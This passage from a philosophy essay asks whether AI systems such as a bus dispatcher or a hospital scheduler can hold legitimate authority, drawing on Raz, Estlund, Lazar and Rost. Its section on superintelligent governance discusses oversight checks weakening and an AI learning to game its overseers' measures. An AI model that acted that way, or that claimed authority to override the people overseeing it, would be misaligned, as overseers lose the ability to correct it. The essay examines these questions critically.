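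Suppose she does the same thing under the landowner's board that saves 30 per cent. If she does wrong merely by defying the board, then it has a power to impose duties, and Marmor is right to separate that power from its legitimacy. If her only possible fault is that she risked wasting water, the board is only a good guide, as Adams would say. The second answer seems more plausible, because her neighbours had no part in the decision she ignored.

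If the panel of engineers publishes its reasons, answers to a court and saves 30 per cent, Adams can accept its authority even though nobody elected it. Those who think the residents must decide together can accept it only if the residents have agreed to hand the matter over.

Choosing between a hybrid theory and counting fairness among people's reasons is harder, because the two views often agree. They disagree when a generally fair procedure treats someone unfairly. Suppose a clerk wrongly strikes one resident off the electoral roll in the town whose elected board saves 17 per cent, and she can neither vote nor appeal. A hybrid theory that judges the board as a whole implies that she is bound like everyone else. If fairness matters because it gives each resident a reason, her reason to defer is much weaker than her neighbours', and the board may have authority over them but not over her.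 This second answer seems better, and it also preserves Raz's idea that the same body can have authority over one person and not another.

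## Whether an AI system can hold authority or only carry someone else's

The three procedural conditions of consent, participation and appeal all depend on who is giving the order, because people consent to someone's authority, take part in someone's decision, and appeal to someone who can change it. Residents who object to a water board's daily limits know where to send the objection. If a program set the limits, they would first have to find out whose authority the limits rested on.

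It is often unclear whose authority an AI system's instruction carries, because several parties have shaped it. Suppose a bus company uses an AI model, rented from a provider, to dispatch its drivers. A driver tells the system that she feels slightly dizzy and has skipped breakfast. It tells her to stop at Mill Road, wait for a relief driver and not drive again that day. The provider requires its model to give basic safety information whenever a life may be at risk. The company has a rule that unfit drivers must stop and lose the rest of the day's pay. But the system decided that this driver was unfit and chose Mill Road without a decision from anyone at either firm.

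While the driver was dizzy, she ought to have stopped, whatever anyone told her. An hour later, after eating, she feels fine. If she still has a duty to stay off the road, it probably comes from the order she was given.

### What it takes to give an order

Raz thinks that only someone with certain abilities can claim authority. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, report that he divides these into normative and material conditions. The normative conditions are the abilities to work out what the relevant reasons favour and to act accordingly. The more modest material conditions are that an authority can communicate its directives to the people they are for, and that those people can tell that a directive exists, and what it requires, without weighing the reasons again.

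The dispatching system can communicate with drivers. Its order also passes the other material test because the driver can understand "do not drive again today" without knowing anything about dizziness. If the system had told her to drive only when it was sensible, she would have had to answer the question the order was meant to settle. Luna did worse on this test because it wrote an attendance policy, forgot it and excused every late arrival, so the staff of Andon Market could hardly tell whether the policy was in force.

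Rabanos and Spaić add another condition, the ability to issue directives at all. This is more controversial, because many philosophers think words are an order only if somebody means them as one.

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, the legal philosopher David Enoch explains why intention might matter by comparing three ways of giving people reasons. If you are about to tell a colleague exactly what you think of him, a friend may point out that the scene will harm the department, which shows you a reason you already had. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives you a new reason to buy less, but only by changing the facts, since you already had reason to save money. Enoch calls this triggering a reason. *Giving Practical Reasons* opens with an example of the third way, in which Enoch asks you to read a mediocre draft on a subject that bores you, and you now have a reason to read it because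 he asked. He calls this robust reason-giving, and he regards authority as the power to give people duties in the same way.

Edmundson's *Because I Said So* sets out Enoch's conditions for robust reason-giving. The speaker must intend to give the hearer a reason, communicate this intention and intend the hearer to recognise it, and intend the reason to depend on that recognition. The attempt succeeds only if the hearer lets the intention play its part in her reasoning and already has some general reason to do what such a speaker intends. A driver, for example, might have a general duty to follow her dispatcher's instructions about work. Robust reason-giving is thus a special case of triggering, distinguished by the speaker's intentions.

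Without this structure, a command may not be the source of the duty to follow it. In Estlund's example, a dictator will make innocent people suffer if a minister disobeys the dictator's child. Maring (2016), in *What's the Problem with Political Authority?*, points out that the minister's duty doesn't come from the child's word, because a mechanical device that set off the same violence could play the child's part. The minister already had a duty to save innocent lives when he easily could.

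Like that device, a dispatching system with no intentions could still change what the driver ought to do. Once a relief driver is on the way to Mill Road, the current driver has good reason to wait there. A dog that scratches at the door also gives its owner a reason to open it, but the dog has no authority over her.

Edmundson finds Enoch's conditions too strong. People who give orders seldom care why others comply, and a dispatcher who wants a bus off the road would be happy for the driver to stop because she felt ill. This seems right, but it does little to show that an AI system can hold authority. Edmundson relaxes what the speaker must intend about the hearer's motives, but still thinks that anyone who tries to exercise authority must intend to make a moral principle apply.

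Whether AI systems have intentions is disputed. Rabanos and Spaić think they have none, but their main example is GPT-4 drafting a gun-control statute on request in February 2024. Luna did much more than that, pursuing a goal for months and choosing its own means. Rabanos and Spaić also quote ChatGPT's statement that it has no intentions, though they concede that such answers reveal little about how a model works. They mention Michael Bratman's view of intentions as attitudes that commit people to plans. If intending requires only something that plays that role, the dispatching system arguably intends the driver to stop, since it books a relief, tells the driver where to wait and changes the place if the relief gets stuck in traffic. If intending also requires a conscious mind, nobody can say whether the system intends anything.

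For Darwall, an order is a demand from someone who can hold the hearer to account and who is accountable in turn. The system can do some of this. It can ask the driver why she went back to work, and answer when she asks why she had to stop. But if it took her off the road by mistake, it has no wages to lose and, as far as anyone knows, does not mind her reproaches. Companies may not mind reproaches either, but they can lose money, and someone can dismiss their managers. When Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help draft a bill on regulating AI in 2023, the bill included a statement that any errors were those of its human authors. That was sensible, because nobody could have obtained redress from ChatGPT.

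### Law without an author

Rabanos and Spaić argue that an AI system could be a legal authority. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT and put the resulting bill to the city council. Its 35 members passed the bill without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. If a law needs an author who meant what it says, the ordinance seemed not to be law.

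One solution is to rely on a human's intention. Rabanos and Spaić distinguish the intention to make a law of some kind, the intention to produce this particular text, and the intention to change people's behaviour. They think Rosário had the first and third but not the second, because he didn't choose the words. They prefer to drop the requirement of intention altogether. The Swedish philosopher Karl Olivecrona described laws as "independent imperatives", which guide people because they have gone through the proper procedure and carry the label of law, whatever anyone intended. Francesca Poggi does think legislators share an intention to approve a text, but not an intention about what it means.

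Rabanos and Spaić imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules in the forest, adopts it at a meeting and lives by it. One member later discovers that the text came from a thousand cats jumping on typewriters, and that a man collected whatever looked sensible. He announces to the tribe that it has no law. He seems to be mistaken, since the tribe still settles its disputes by the book.

The story is convincing about legal validity, but it hardly makes the cats an authority. The book had legal force only because the tribe held a meeting, and the bill only because the council held a vote. A rule can evidently come from something with no authority if somebody with authority adopts it. The story also doesn't establish that anyone has a moral duty to follow the rule, since the same book might have worked just as well as law if a bully had forced it on the tribe.

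### The bus company's order

On the simplest view, the dispatching system is the company's instrument, and its orders are the company's. Lazar accepts this for software that only applies rules programmed into it, and for any system that its designers or owners effectively control. The driver then needs to have accepted only the company's authority, as she presumably did when she took the job. The company owes her reasons and can cancel the order. A considerable advantage of this view is that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that the computer decided.

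The view that the system only relays the company's decisions fits the facts less well. Nobody at the company thought that skipping breakfast made a driver unfit, and a manager who reads the message may be as surprised as the driver was. A human dispatcher would also decide things the directors had never considered, and we would call her a delegate, so perhaps the system is one too. The company has told its drivers that the system's instructions about fitness and routes count as the company's own. If the system also tells the driver which doctor to see, it has gone beyond its task, and the driver may ignore that instruction.

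A delegate can act without authority of its own if the company has authority and intends certain instructions to count as the company's. This avoids much of the argument about whether machines have intentions. But a human dispatcher accepts her job and can answer for exceeding it. The system cannot do this in any way that would help the driver, so the company has to answer for the system's excesses as well as its ordinary decisions. The driver also has more to agree to, because accepting a manager's right to judge her fitness is different from accepting that the manager may hand this judgement to software.

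The boldest view is that an AI system has authority in its own right. Authority takes more than power, but Lazar comes partway towards this view because he thinks a system itself may hold power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases, and adds that holding power takes neither consciousness nor moral agency.

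Raz's normal justification thesis does not depend on who employs whom. If the driver is worse than the system at judging whether she is fit to drive, the system might have authority over her on that question, much as a doctor might, even after a manager had told her to carry on. This is not absurd when the question is about dizziness, but it would be if the question were about her pay, because no amount of medical skill could entitle the system to decide what the company owes her. A consent theory would be no easier to apply. She would have to give the system a power over her, and would presumably wrong it by disobeying, but it is hard to see what wronging it would involve.

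| If the system is | Whose authority the driver must accept | Who owes her reasons | Who can reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's instrument | The company's | The company | Whoever manages the system for the company |
| The company's delegate | The company's, including its decision to let software judge her fitness | The company, though the system may have to supply the grounds | The system within its limits, and a supervisor above it |
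| An authority in its own right | The system's | The system, if it can owe anything | The system, or someone with authority over it |

The table does not list the provider, although the provider's safety rule helped produce the order. The provider has no contract with the driver, does not know she exists and cannot put her back on the road. But it can change the rule for every business that rents the model, so it owes those businesses reasons for the rule, even if not for the order. On Lazar's view, it also owes the public those reasons.

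### When the model refuses

Now suppose the company is short of drivers and instructs the system never to tell anyone to stop because of mild symptoms. A driver reports mild chest pain, and the system tells him to stop and call an ambulance.

The system is following its provider's rules against the wishes of the business that pays for it, as providers intend. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should treat an operator much like a trusted employer, though its trust is not unconditional. Operators can restrict what Claude does but cannot remove certain protections for users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it will not help with, though it need not say why, and should direct people to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, like Microsoft's draft code, ranks the company's rules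 above the instructions of developers (the businesses that build on its models), and ranks developers above users. By default, it gives no authority to instructions that a model merely comes across, for instance on a web page.

If anyone has authority over the bus company here, it is the provider rather than the AI system, because the company accepted the provider's terms. The provider owes the company reasons for its rules, and only the provider can change them. The model still has to apply them, and it can do so badly. If it treats every yawn as a medical emergency, the company can give it more information, which may change its response. If that fails, the company needs someone at the provider to look into the complaint. The rule that Claude need not explain a refusal also leaves users with less than Lazar or Pettit would want.

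An AI system may refuse a request even when no provider's rule tells it to. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude act as a conscientious objector, declining to take part in something it judges seriously wrong even when Anthropic itself asks. Such a refusal doesn't give Claude authority over the people it refuses, though it looks more like authority of its own than enforcing a provider's rule does. Similarly, an accountant who refuses to falsify the books does not rule her employer, who can look for someone else to do it. The comparison gets weaker when ten thousand firms use the same model, because its scruples then work like a regulation for the whole industry, written in effect by the people who trained it.

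### Deciding well and being entitled to decide

A small number of private employees design the algorithms that shape how everyone else finds information and communicates. Lazar denies that they have proper authority to do this. He argues that the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it come from those people.

Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps seemed likely to identify people who had been near an infected person, and to work best alongside human tracers. But they worked properly on most phones only with Google and Apple's protocol, and the two firms chose a design that protected privacy but could not support human tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that they decided for everyone when public health authorities in democracies should have done so.

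Google and Apple could reply that they gave no orders, that they only declined to build something, as any firm may, and that governments remained free to legislate. That is true, but the reply is weak in an emergency, when the firms' choice settles the matter long before a parliament could. It is stronger for AI rules that stay in force for years, because a legislature that leaves them alone that long has at least had the chance to object.

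Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that much writing about automated decisions overlooks whether those in charge are entitled to decide. Scholars ask whether a system is fair, accurate and efficient, or whether its operators have enough expertise, and treat a good answer as proof of that entitlement. Suppose you are an excellent investor and your friend wastes her money. You would manage her finances carefully and fairly, but this does not entitle you to manage them.

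Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar complaint about public acceptance. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and people tend to stop questioning a system once they use it every day. They add that surveys of trust are still useful, because companies that fear losing public support may behave better.

The example of the friend proves less than it seems to, because her money is her own affair and a follower of Raz can use the independence condition here, as with Darwall's adviser. The safety of a bus full of passengers is not the driver's own affair, and good judgement about her fitness to drive surely counts for something. But if a heart specialist among the passengers told her to stop, she would be wise to listen, yet he could not suspend her for the day. Stone and Mittelstadt can also explain why she should stop when the danger is real, whoever tells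 her to. They point out that apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its law against murder, although the regime was illegitimate.

Stone and Mittelstadt object to automation when it creates new relations of power, which happens when an outside supplier begins to make substantive choices or when software changes what a decision-maker can do. One of their examples is the British government's trial of a ChatGPT-powered chatbot for its website, which gave OpenAI some control over how the public deals with the state. They accept that some automated decisions need no fresh authorisation. If the law already allows employers to take unfit drivers off the road, a bus company can use that power through software. Himmelreich had argued that AI creates no new need for legitimacy where it serves institutions that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that adding a new party to the relation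 is enough to create that need, regardless of the amount of coercion.

This reply may apply too widely. A bus company that adopts a medical association's guidelines on fitness to drive also lets outsiders shape its decisions, yet hardly anyone thinks the public should have authorised the guidelines. However, the company can read the guidelines and depart from them, whereas it cannot rewrite a model's training. The case for separate authorisation is therefore stronger the less the company can alter the system it has bought.

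Authorisation does not have to involve a vote on technical details. Stone and Mittelstadt draw a comparison with insurance, where legislatures and regulators decide who may sell policies and on what conditions, but leave insurers to set each premium. A legislature could similarly decide whether software may take drivers off the road and what those drivers may lose as a result, and leave the medical thresholds to experts. The provider's staff would still write rules for the model, but within limits somebody else had set.

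### Whose order was it?

Some of the facts that would settle this are in written documents. The driver's contract and the company's handbook should show whose instructions she has agreed to follow, and on which subjects. The provider's terms should show what the company may change. If no document puts the system in charge of fitness, it may only be giving advice, even if its tone is commanding.

To find out whether the system is only applying the company's rule, the company could run 200 old messages from drivers through the newest version of the model without changing the rule. If the new version reaches a different verdict on 30 of them, the rule leaves at least 15 per cent of cases unsettled. The system is then exercising discretion and is not just an instrument, unless its verdicts vary at random, which would make it a faulty instrument.

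People can easily exaggerate how much control a supervisor has over an AI system. Suppose she can cancel any order, but the system sends drivers 1,800 a day and she needs 40 seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take 20 hours. If she reviews only the orders that drivers object to, and 30 drivers object each day, she needs 20 minutes. A company that sends her these objections immediately has much better control than one whose supervisor approves orders in bulk, particularly if it has records of her cancelling some orders.

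It also matters who pays when an order turns out to be wrong. A company that reimburses the driver for her lost wages is treating the order as its own. If the company sends her to the provider and the provider sends her back, both have used power over her, but neither is willing to claim authority for the order.

At Andon Market, these facts mostly suggest that the lab held the authority, since it paid the staff and could overrule Luna. Luna, which had a poor memory, gave everyday instructions as the lab's delegate, and the dismissal was the lab's.

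## Whether better decisions by AI would be enough

Luna kept forgetting its own rules, so the staff of Andon Market had little reason to treat it as an authority. A fairer test of Raz's theory is a system that decides better than the people it directs. Suppose a hospital ward installs a system that tells the nurses which patient to see next, when to call a doctor and who works which shift, and patients do better when the nurses follow it than when they rely on their own judgement. If good decisions can ever be enough for authority, they should be enough here. But for the system to have authority, the nurses would have to be able to find out that it decides better, and some philosophers think that even then they would have no duty to obey it.

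### An authority that nobody can recognise

Suppose the hospital has ten programs to choose from. One is correct for 95 of every 100 patients, the other nine are correct for 60, and the nurses are correct for 80. Nobody can tell which program is the best. A nurse who picks one at random and obeys it will be correct for about 64 patients in 100 on average, so she would do better to trust her own judgment unless she could identify the best program.

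In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz deals with such cases by adding a knowability condition. Someone has authority only if the people subject to it can form a reliable belief that the authority passes both of Raz's tests, the normal justification thesis and the independence condition. They need only be able to find this out by reasonable inquiry, and more inquiry is reasonable when they stand to gain more from obeying.

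Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can often meet this condition. She argues that a nurse could know that the system passed both tests without knowing that it was a legitimate authority. Like Raz, Placani distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. A scientist, for example, may base her research on a theory she doesn't believe. If the system passes Raz's main test, the nurse will do better by treating its orders as binding. Placani thinks this gives the nurse a reason to act as if the system had authority, but no evidence that it does.

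Raz can answer that, except in special cases, having authority simply means passing the tests, so a nurse who knows that the system passes them knows that it has authority. Placani's objection works only if legitimacy requires something more than passing the tests. If it does, Raz's whole theory is wrong, whether or not people can know that an authority is legitimate. Darwall's complaint about the wrong kind of reason was similar and received the same answer.

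Placani also points out that the two values the independence condition compares, deciding well and deciding for oneself, may have no common scale. The system may know which words are most likely to calm a dying man, but the nurse has sat with him for three weeks. It is hard to say how much better the system's words would have to be before she ought to use them over her own. Raz concedes that in some cases it is "undetermined" whether a person is subject to an authority. This probably doesn't undermine his account, because the hospital is claiming a power over the nurse, and where nobody can establish that claim, she may choose her own words.

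A more serious problem is that the nurse needs to know what counts as a better decision. Raz often writes of conforming to "right reason", but Placani complains that he never fully explains it, and people with different values would judge the system by different standards. The preemption thesis makes this harder, because a nurse who sets her own assessment aside may never learn which orders were mistaken. She is still free to think about the orders, however, and the hospital can review a sample of cases afterwards. Whether she would learn anything from a review depends on the kind of decision.

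### What a track record can show

The nurses can learn that the system is better than they are at spotting infections without understanding how it works. Suppose they and the system each assess 100 patients for a blood infection, and laboratory results the next day show who was right. Both are right about 85 patients, only the system about 10 and only the nurses about 5, so the system leads by 95 to 90. But if the two were equally good, and so equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the system would still be right in at least 10 of the 15 disagreements about 15 per cent of the time. After 1,000 patients at the same rates, it would have been right in 100 of 150 disagreements, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.

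Rare disasters take much longer to rule out. A system that causes a death once in every 333 decisions on average has about one chance in 20 of causing none in 1,000 decisions, so a clean record of that length is only moderately reassuring. The record also covers only one version of the system and one kind of patient, so it is weaker evidence once the system is updated or moved to a children's ward.

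Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. The system predicts that a 30-year-old has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if she gets it and would then live another 40 years, while a 70-year-old has an 80 per cent chance and would live another 10. The younger patient can expect to gain 20 years and the older one 8, so a system designed to maximise years of life would give the bed to the younger patient, while one designed to maximise the number of lives saved would give it to the older. Hospital records will eventually show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether the system should count years or lives. If the nurses disagree about that, even perfect predictions would not show them that the system makes the right choice.

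### Citizens who will never be convinced

Disagreement about values also creates a problem within Raz's theory. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) asks whether an authority can bind people who do not believe it is legitimate. He finds support for both answers in Raz's writings and argues that Raz needs both.

Raz's reply to the anarchist depends on people believing in the authority. He says that someone who obeys keeps her "ultimate self-reliance" because she judges for herself whom to obey. Obedience can produce good results without that belief. A nurse who thinks an AI system is useless but follows it for fear of dismissal treats her patients just as well as a colleague who trusts it, but she is not relying on her own judgement about whom to follow.

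Raz also thinks a government may act on true views about what makes a life good, even if many citizens reject them. He describes Nazis and religious extremists as "the people we need a government to control". If a government had authority only over those who believed in its legitimacy, it would have none over these groups.

Raz might require only that people could find out that the government is legitimate. He says that people of normal capacities can in principle understand that a justified principle is justified. Kirby answers that on questions such as abortion and animal rights, long inquiry has entrenched the disagreement. He imagines that Robert Nozick's political theory is true and that John Rawls studies it carefully but still cannot see that it is. Rawls might have seen it if he had held different beliefs, but in that sense Kirby's dog might also have seen it, if the dog had been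 a libertarian philosopher.

In one passage, Raz seems to suggest a compromise in which a government has authority over those who accept it and only a right to coerce the rest. Kirby thinks this has a serious drawback, because someone who rejects the government could never break its laws if they never bound her. The state could then restrain her but not punish her for disobedience.

The dilemma would be acute if a country put an AI system in charge of end-of-life care. Even if the system's values were correct, a third of the citizens might conclude after honest inquiry that those values were wrong. If authority requires that these citizens can come to believe in it, the system has no authority over them. If authority does not require this, they have a duty to obey a machine against their considered judgement, which is what the anarchist objected to. The dilemma hardly arises with blood infections,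 because the laboratory results will convince nearly everyone.

### Replacing one's own reasons with the system's verdict

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how far people should defer to AI systems about what to believe. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, someone who consults a system that reliably outperforms her should replace her own reasons with its verdict rather than add it to them, because mixing in a weaker judgement tends to lower accuracy. The case for such deference can look even stronger with machines than with human experts, since machines do not get tired, can improve quickly and have no careers to protect.

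Lange thinks the standard objections are also stronger for machines. A doctor may notice something the system never saw but assume the system took it into account, because it is usually right. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their knowledge, whereas a system may give no such warning. Systems that choose what people read can also influence the opinions people use to judge those systems. If a doctor replaces her own reasons for a diagnosis with the system's unexplained verdict, she can examine only the system's record.

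Designers can meet some of these objections. For example, a system can attach a probability to each answer, and users can check whether about 90 per cent of the answers given a 90 per cent probability are right. But this check works only for questions where someone later establishes the correct answer.

Lange would instead have people treat the system's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, they would defer to it unless the question falls outside the system's proven field, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or they have evidence that the system may well not have considered.

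This is closer to Raz's view than it sounds. Someone who defers except in Lange's exceptions does not weigh the verdict against her own reasons when she defers, and Raz holds that an order replaces only the reasons the authority was meant to take into account. Lange's exceptions are a better guide to when not to defer than merely feeling sure, because a nurse can often recognise them without redoing the system's reasoning. If she sees a patient hide his tablets, for instance, she knows something that is not in his records. Watching for such things also keeps her in practice, and Lange fears that experts who always defer will lose the skill to notice when a system goes wrong.

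Even if AI preemptionism were right, it would not follow that anyone had to obey an AI system. A nurse can be 70 per cent confident that a patient has an infection, but she must either treat him or not. Her colleagues may need her to follow a schedule even if she thinks it is mistaken. If she rejects a correct diagnosis, she makes an error that may harm the patient, but she does not disobey anyone.

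### A ruler far more able than its subjects

The nurses can check the system's work because a laboratory gives them the answers. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what happens when people can no longer judge an authority's performance. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, such as verifying that countries comply with a treaty. He assumes that the system is trying to do its job and that human institutions have the legal power to suspend it.

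Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than most legislators, but the legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With an AI system far more able than its overseers, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the system does. The overseers would also learn less from its track record, because the system might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it might learn to produce good scores on whatever measures they used.

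This conclusion is partly true by definition, since Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to break the checks that work for existing institutions. Whether a particular AI system is that far ahead of its overseers is a separate question, and the answer may vary by task. Rost also distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if they could see all of it. But people can sometimes verify a result without following the reasoning. For example, a fairly simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read. The intensive care bed example supports Rost's argument better, because no such program could check whether the system was right to count years instead of lives.

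Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising route to legitimacy for such a system, but he reads Raz too strictly. He says Raz limits his thesis to cases where subjects can "independently evaluate the authority's performance", and cites only *The Morality of Freedom*. In his 2006 article, Raz requires only that people can form a reliable belief, and he does not say that each person must evaluate the authority herself. In a 1998 article that Kirby quotes, Raz says that most of people's justified beliefs rest partly on testimony. So if competent auditors had tested the system and a patient had good reason to trust them, she could know from their findings that it was better.

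Rost's word "independently" is right in another sense, because the auditors cannot rely on the system's own report of its success. If only another AI system could audit it, people would need grounds for trusting the auditor, and those grounds would eventually have to include a check that humans can make. Rost's worry about very capable systems therefore still holds after the correction, but it applies to what people can find out together rather than what each can find out alone.

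### From expert to boss

Suppose that, after decades of audits, no reasonable person doubts that a certain AI system would govern the country better than its parliament does. David Estlund would still deny that the system was entitled to govern. He accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but asks what makes them boss. Rost reports that Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to legitimate authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

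Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, makes a similar objection to Raz's normal justification thesis. He adds that the thesis fits well with the idea that authorities exist to serve their subjects, but does not follow from it. This seems right. A gardener's job is to serve his employers, but even the best gardener in town does not work for people until they hire him.

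Estlund opposes rule by human experts mainly because people could reasonably disagree about who the experts are. This objection gets weaker as the evidence of expertise gets better, and it has no force on the present assumption. To oppose rule by AI, he would need another reason, such as the value of people governing themselves.

However, self-government can lead to avoidable deaths, including those of people who did not choose it. Suppose the system could prevent 500 deaths a year by running the country's emergency services, but the voters reject it because they would rather stay in charge. Some of the 500 are children, who had no vote. It would be hard to justify the decision to their parents by saying that the voters valued their independence. Estlund's theory of normative consent makes this objection harder for him to answer. If the airline passenger's refusal to help the injured was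 void because it was wrong, perhaps the voters' refusal is void too, and the system has authority over them as if they had agreed.

Much of the benefit may be available without giving the system authority. If the emergency services took its advice but could still reject it, they might prevent 460 of the 500 deaths. The case for giving the system authority would then rest on the other 40. That is still a lot of people, but the power to reject its advice may also save lives. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that would kill 10,000 people unless humans could overrule the system, keeping that power would save an average of 100 lives a year.

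The figures could also come out the other way, and the voters might then do a serious wrong by refusing. They would wrong the people who died, but that would not oblige them to obey a system nobody had appointed. A city that wrongly refuses to hire enough firefighters does not have to obey the applicants it turned away. The passenger on the crashed plane had no time to set up anything better, whereas a parliament can pass a law that puts the system in charge of ambulances and can repeal it later. If parliament has a duty to save the 40, it should pass that law. The deaths that result from not having such a law are the best argument for passing one, but the system would get its authority from the law.

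### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that people will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak, the report relied on people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic disputed the report, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

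Predicting that people will hand power to AI is different from thinking they should. According to NDTV Profit, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea of such a handover is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people there don't always think it would be good.

Two of Amodei's rivals had already spoken out against people giving up control, without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports both remarks.

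Amodei replied in a long post on 25 November that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

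The efficiency part of the argument carries over to AI, and it is essentially Estlund's point. Other parts of the case against autocracy carry over less well. An autocrat sets himself above his equals, and his subjects can expect him to look after himself and his friends. An AI system might not do either of these things, but its owners might, and Amodei has warned that AI companies could usurp power. His "never" is also too strong. If voters could prevent 40 deaths a year by giving up a little control over ambulances, they should at least consider it.

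### Governing people and completing a task

Amodei distinguishes governing the world from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks AI systems that complete whole tasks could save many lives, but he would consider limiting how far AI systems build their successors, and might slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. He adds that people may prefer to do some things themselves even if AI systems do them better.

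The Straits Times notes that his post did not address two of his earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that people want to hand matters over to AI when lives or safety are at stake. That could fit his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give orders to people or to other AI systems. He has not contradicted himself, because he was predicting this rather than recommending it. But a system that completes a task by giving people orders is also governing them.

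The system on the ward is an example. The hospital's directors see staffing the ward as a task, much as a passenger in a driverless car sees driving. But for a nurse who has to work on Christmas night, it is a matter of who governs her working life. Unlike the passenger, who chooses the destination and can tell the car to stop, the nurse did not choose how the system balances cost, safety and her evenings at home. The system also achieves its goal by directing her.

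A manager's job therefore falls on both sides of Amodei's distinction. When the system chooses the nurse's next patient, it helps with something she is already trying to do, and later results will show whether it was right. Its superiority is then a strong reason to follow it. When it assigns night shifts or recommends a dismissal, the question is what is fair, which no record of results can settle, as with the warehouse rota. The case against autocracy has some force here, but it does not apply "word for word", because the nurse can resign and a parliament can regulate her employer.

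The boundary may also move. Rost expects people to give a successful system more to do, to let it exceed its mandate in a crisis and approve this afterwards, and to have trouble defining the limits of its field. A system that identifies which patients need attention can also work out how many nurses the ward requires, then which nurses are slow, and then whom the hospital could do without. The directors might approve each step as a task without deciding that software should govern the staff. They could guard against this by listing the decisions that people must make, starting with discipline and dismissal, and by letting the system's other powers lapse each year unless managers and staff agree to renew them.

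## What experiments show about consent, voice and appeal

Experiments can show whether people keep a rule more readily when they have voted for it, whether appeals improve decisions, and whether a hearing makes people more likely to call a decision legitimate. A hospital's directors might use such findings to judge what difference it would make if their scheduling system's powers lapsed each year unless the staff renewed them. But no experiment can show by itself that a decision is legitimate, because people can be wrong about that.

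*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were told that an AI manager would assess their performance and pick the best player for a bonus. They rated AI managers on qualities such as fairness and competence before and after the decision. The choice was actually random, so participants were judging an assessment that never happened. Such ratings measure perceived fairness or perceived legitimacy. They help to explain why people obey, and so whether a manager has de facto authority, but a manager can receive high ratings that it doesn't deserve.

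### A fine that players chose, and the same fine imposed

People who vote for a rule probably like it more than people who vote against it. If they also follow it more closely, that may be because of who they are rather than because they voted. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) found a way to separate these two explanations.

In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University were divided into groups of four and played a game for money in pairs within each group. In each round, each player chose whether to cooperate. Both earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. Each player therefore earned more by refusing, whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if neither did. Over ten rounds, cooperation fell from 32 per cent to 7 per cent.

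The students then voted on whether to fine any player who didn't cooperate when their partner did, which would cut that player's score from 60 points to 48. The computer randomly selected whether a group's votes would count. If they didn't count, it randomly selected whether the fine would apply. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had determined this, then played ten more rounds.

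In the first round under the fine, 72 per cent of players cooperated if their group had adopted it by vote and 50 per cent if the computer had imposed it. But groups that adopt a fine by voting contain more people who wanted one, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared players who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated if the vote had decided and 58 per cent if the computer had. Only luck and other people's votes determined which of these players got the fine by vote and which got it from the computer, so the 24-point difference is good evidence that the vote itself mattered.

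The vote showed players that others in their group wanted the fine too, but this information seems to explain only about a fifth of the vote's effect. The researchers tested this in further sessions with 148 students, in which the computer usually ignored the votes but told players roughly how many people had supported the fine. Among supporters who knew that at least two of their group of four had voted for it, 62.5 per cent cooperated when the computer imposed it.

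The vote also affected whether the fine benefited the players. If those who voted for it had met only one another, then at the first-round rates of cooperation they would have averaged about 43 points under a fine they had chosen, 38 under one the computer had imposed, and 39 with no fine. A follower of Raz can therefore have a reason within his theory to want a vote. When the benefit of following a directive depends on whether others follow it too, the vote can determine whether the directive passes his test.

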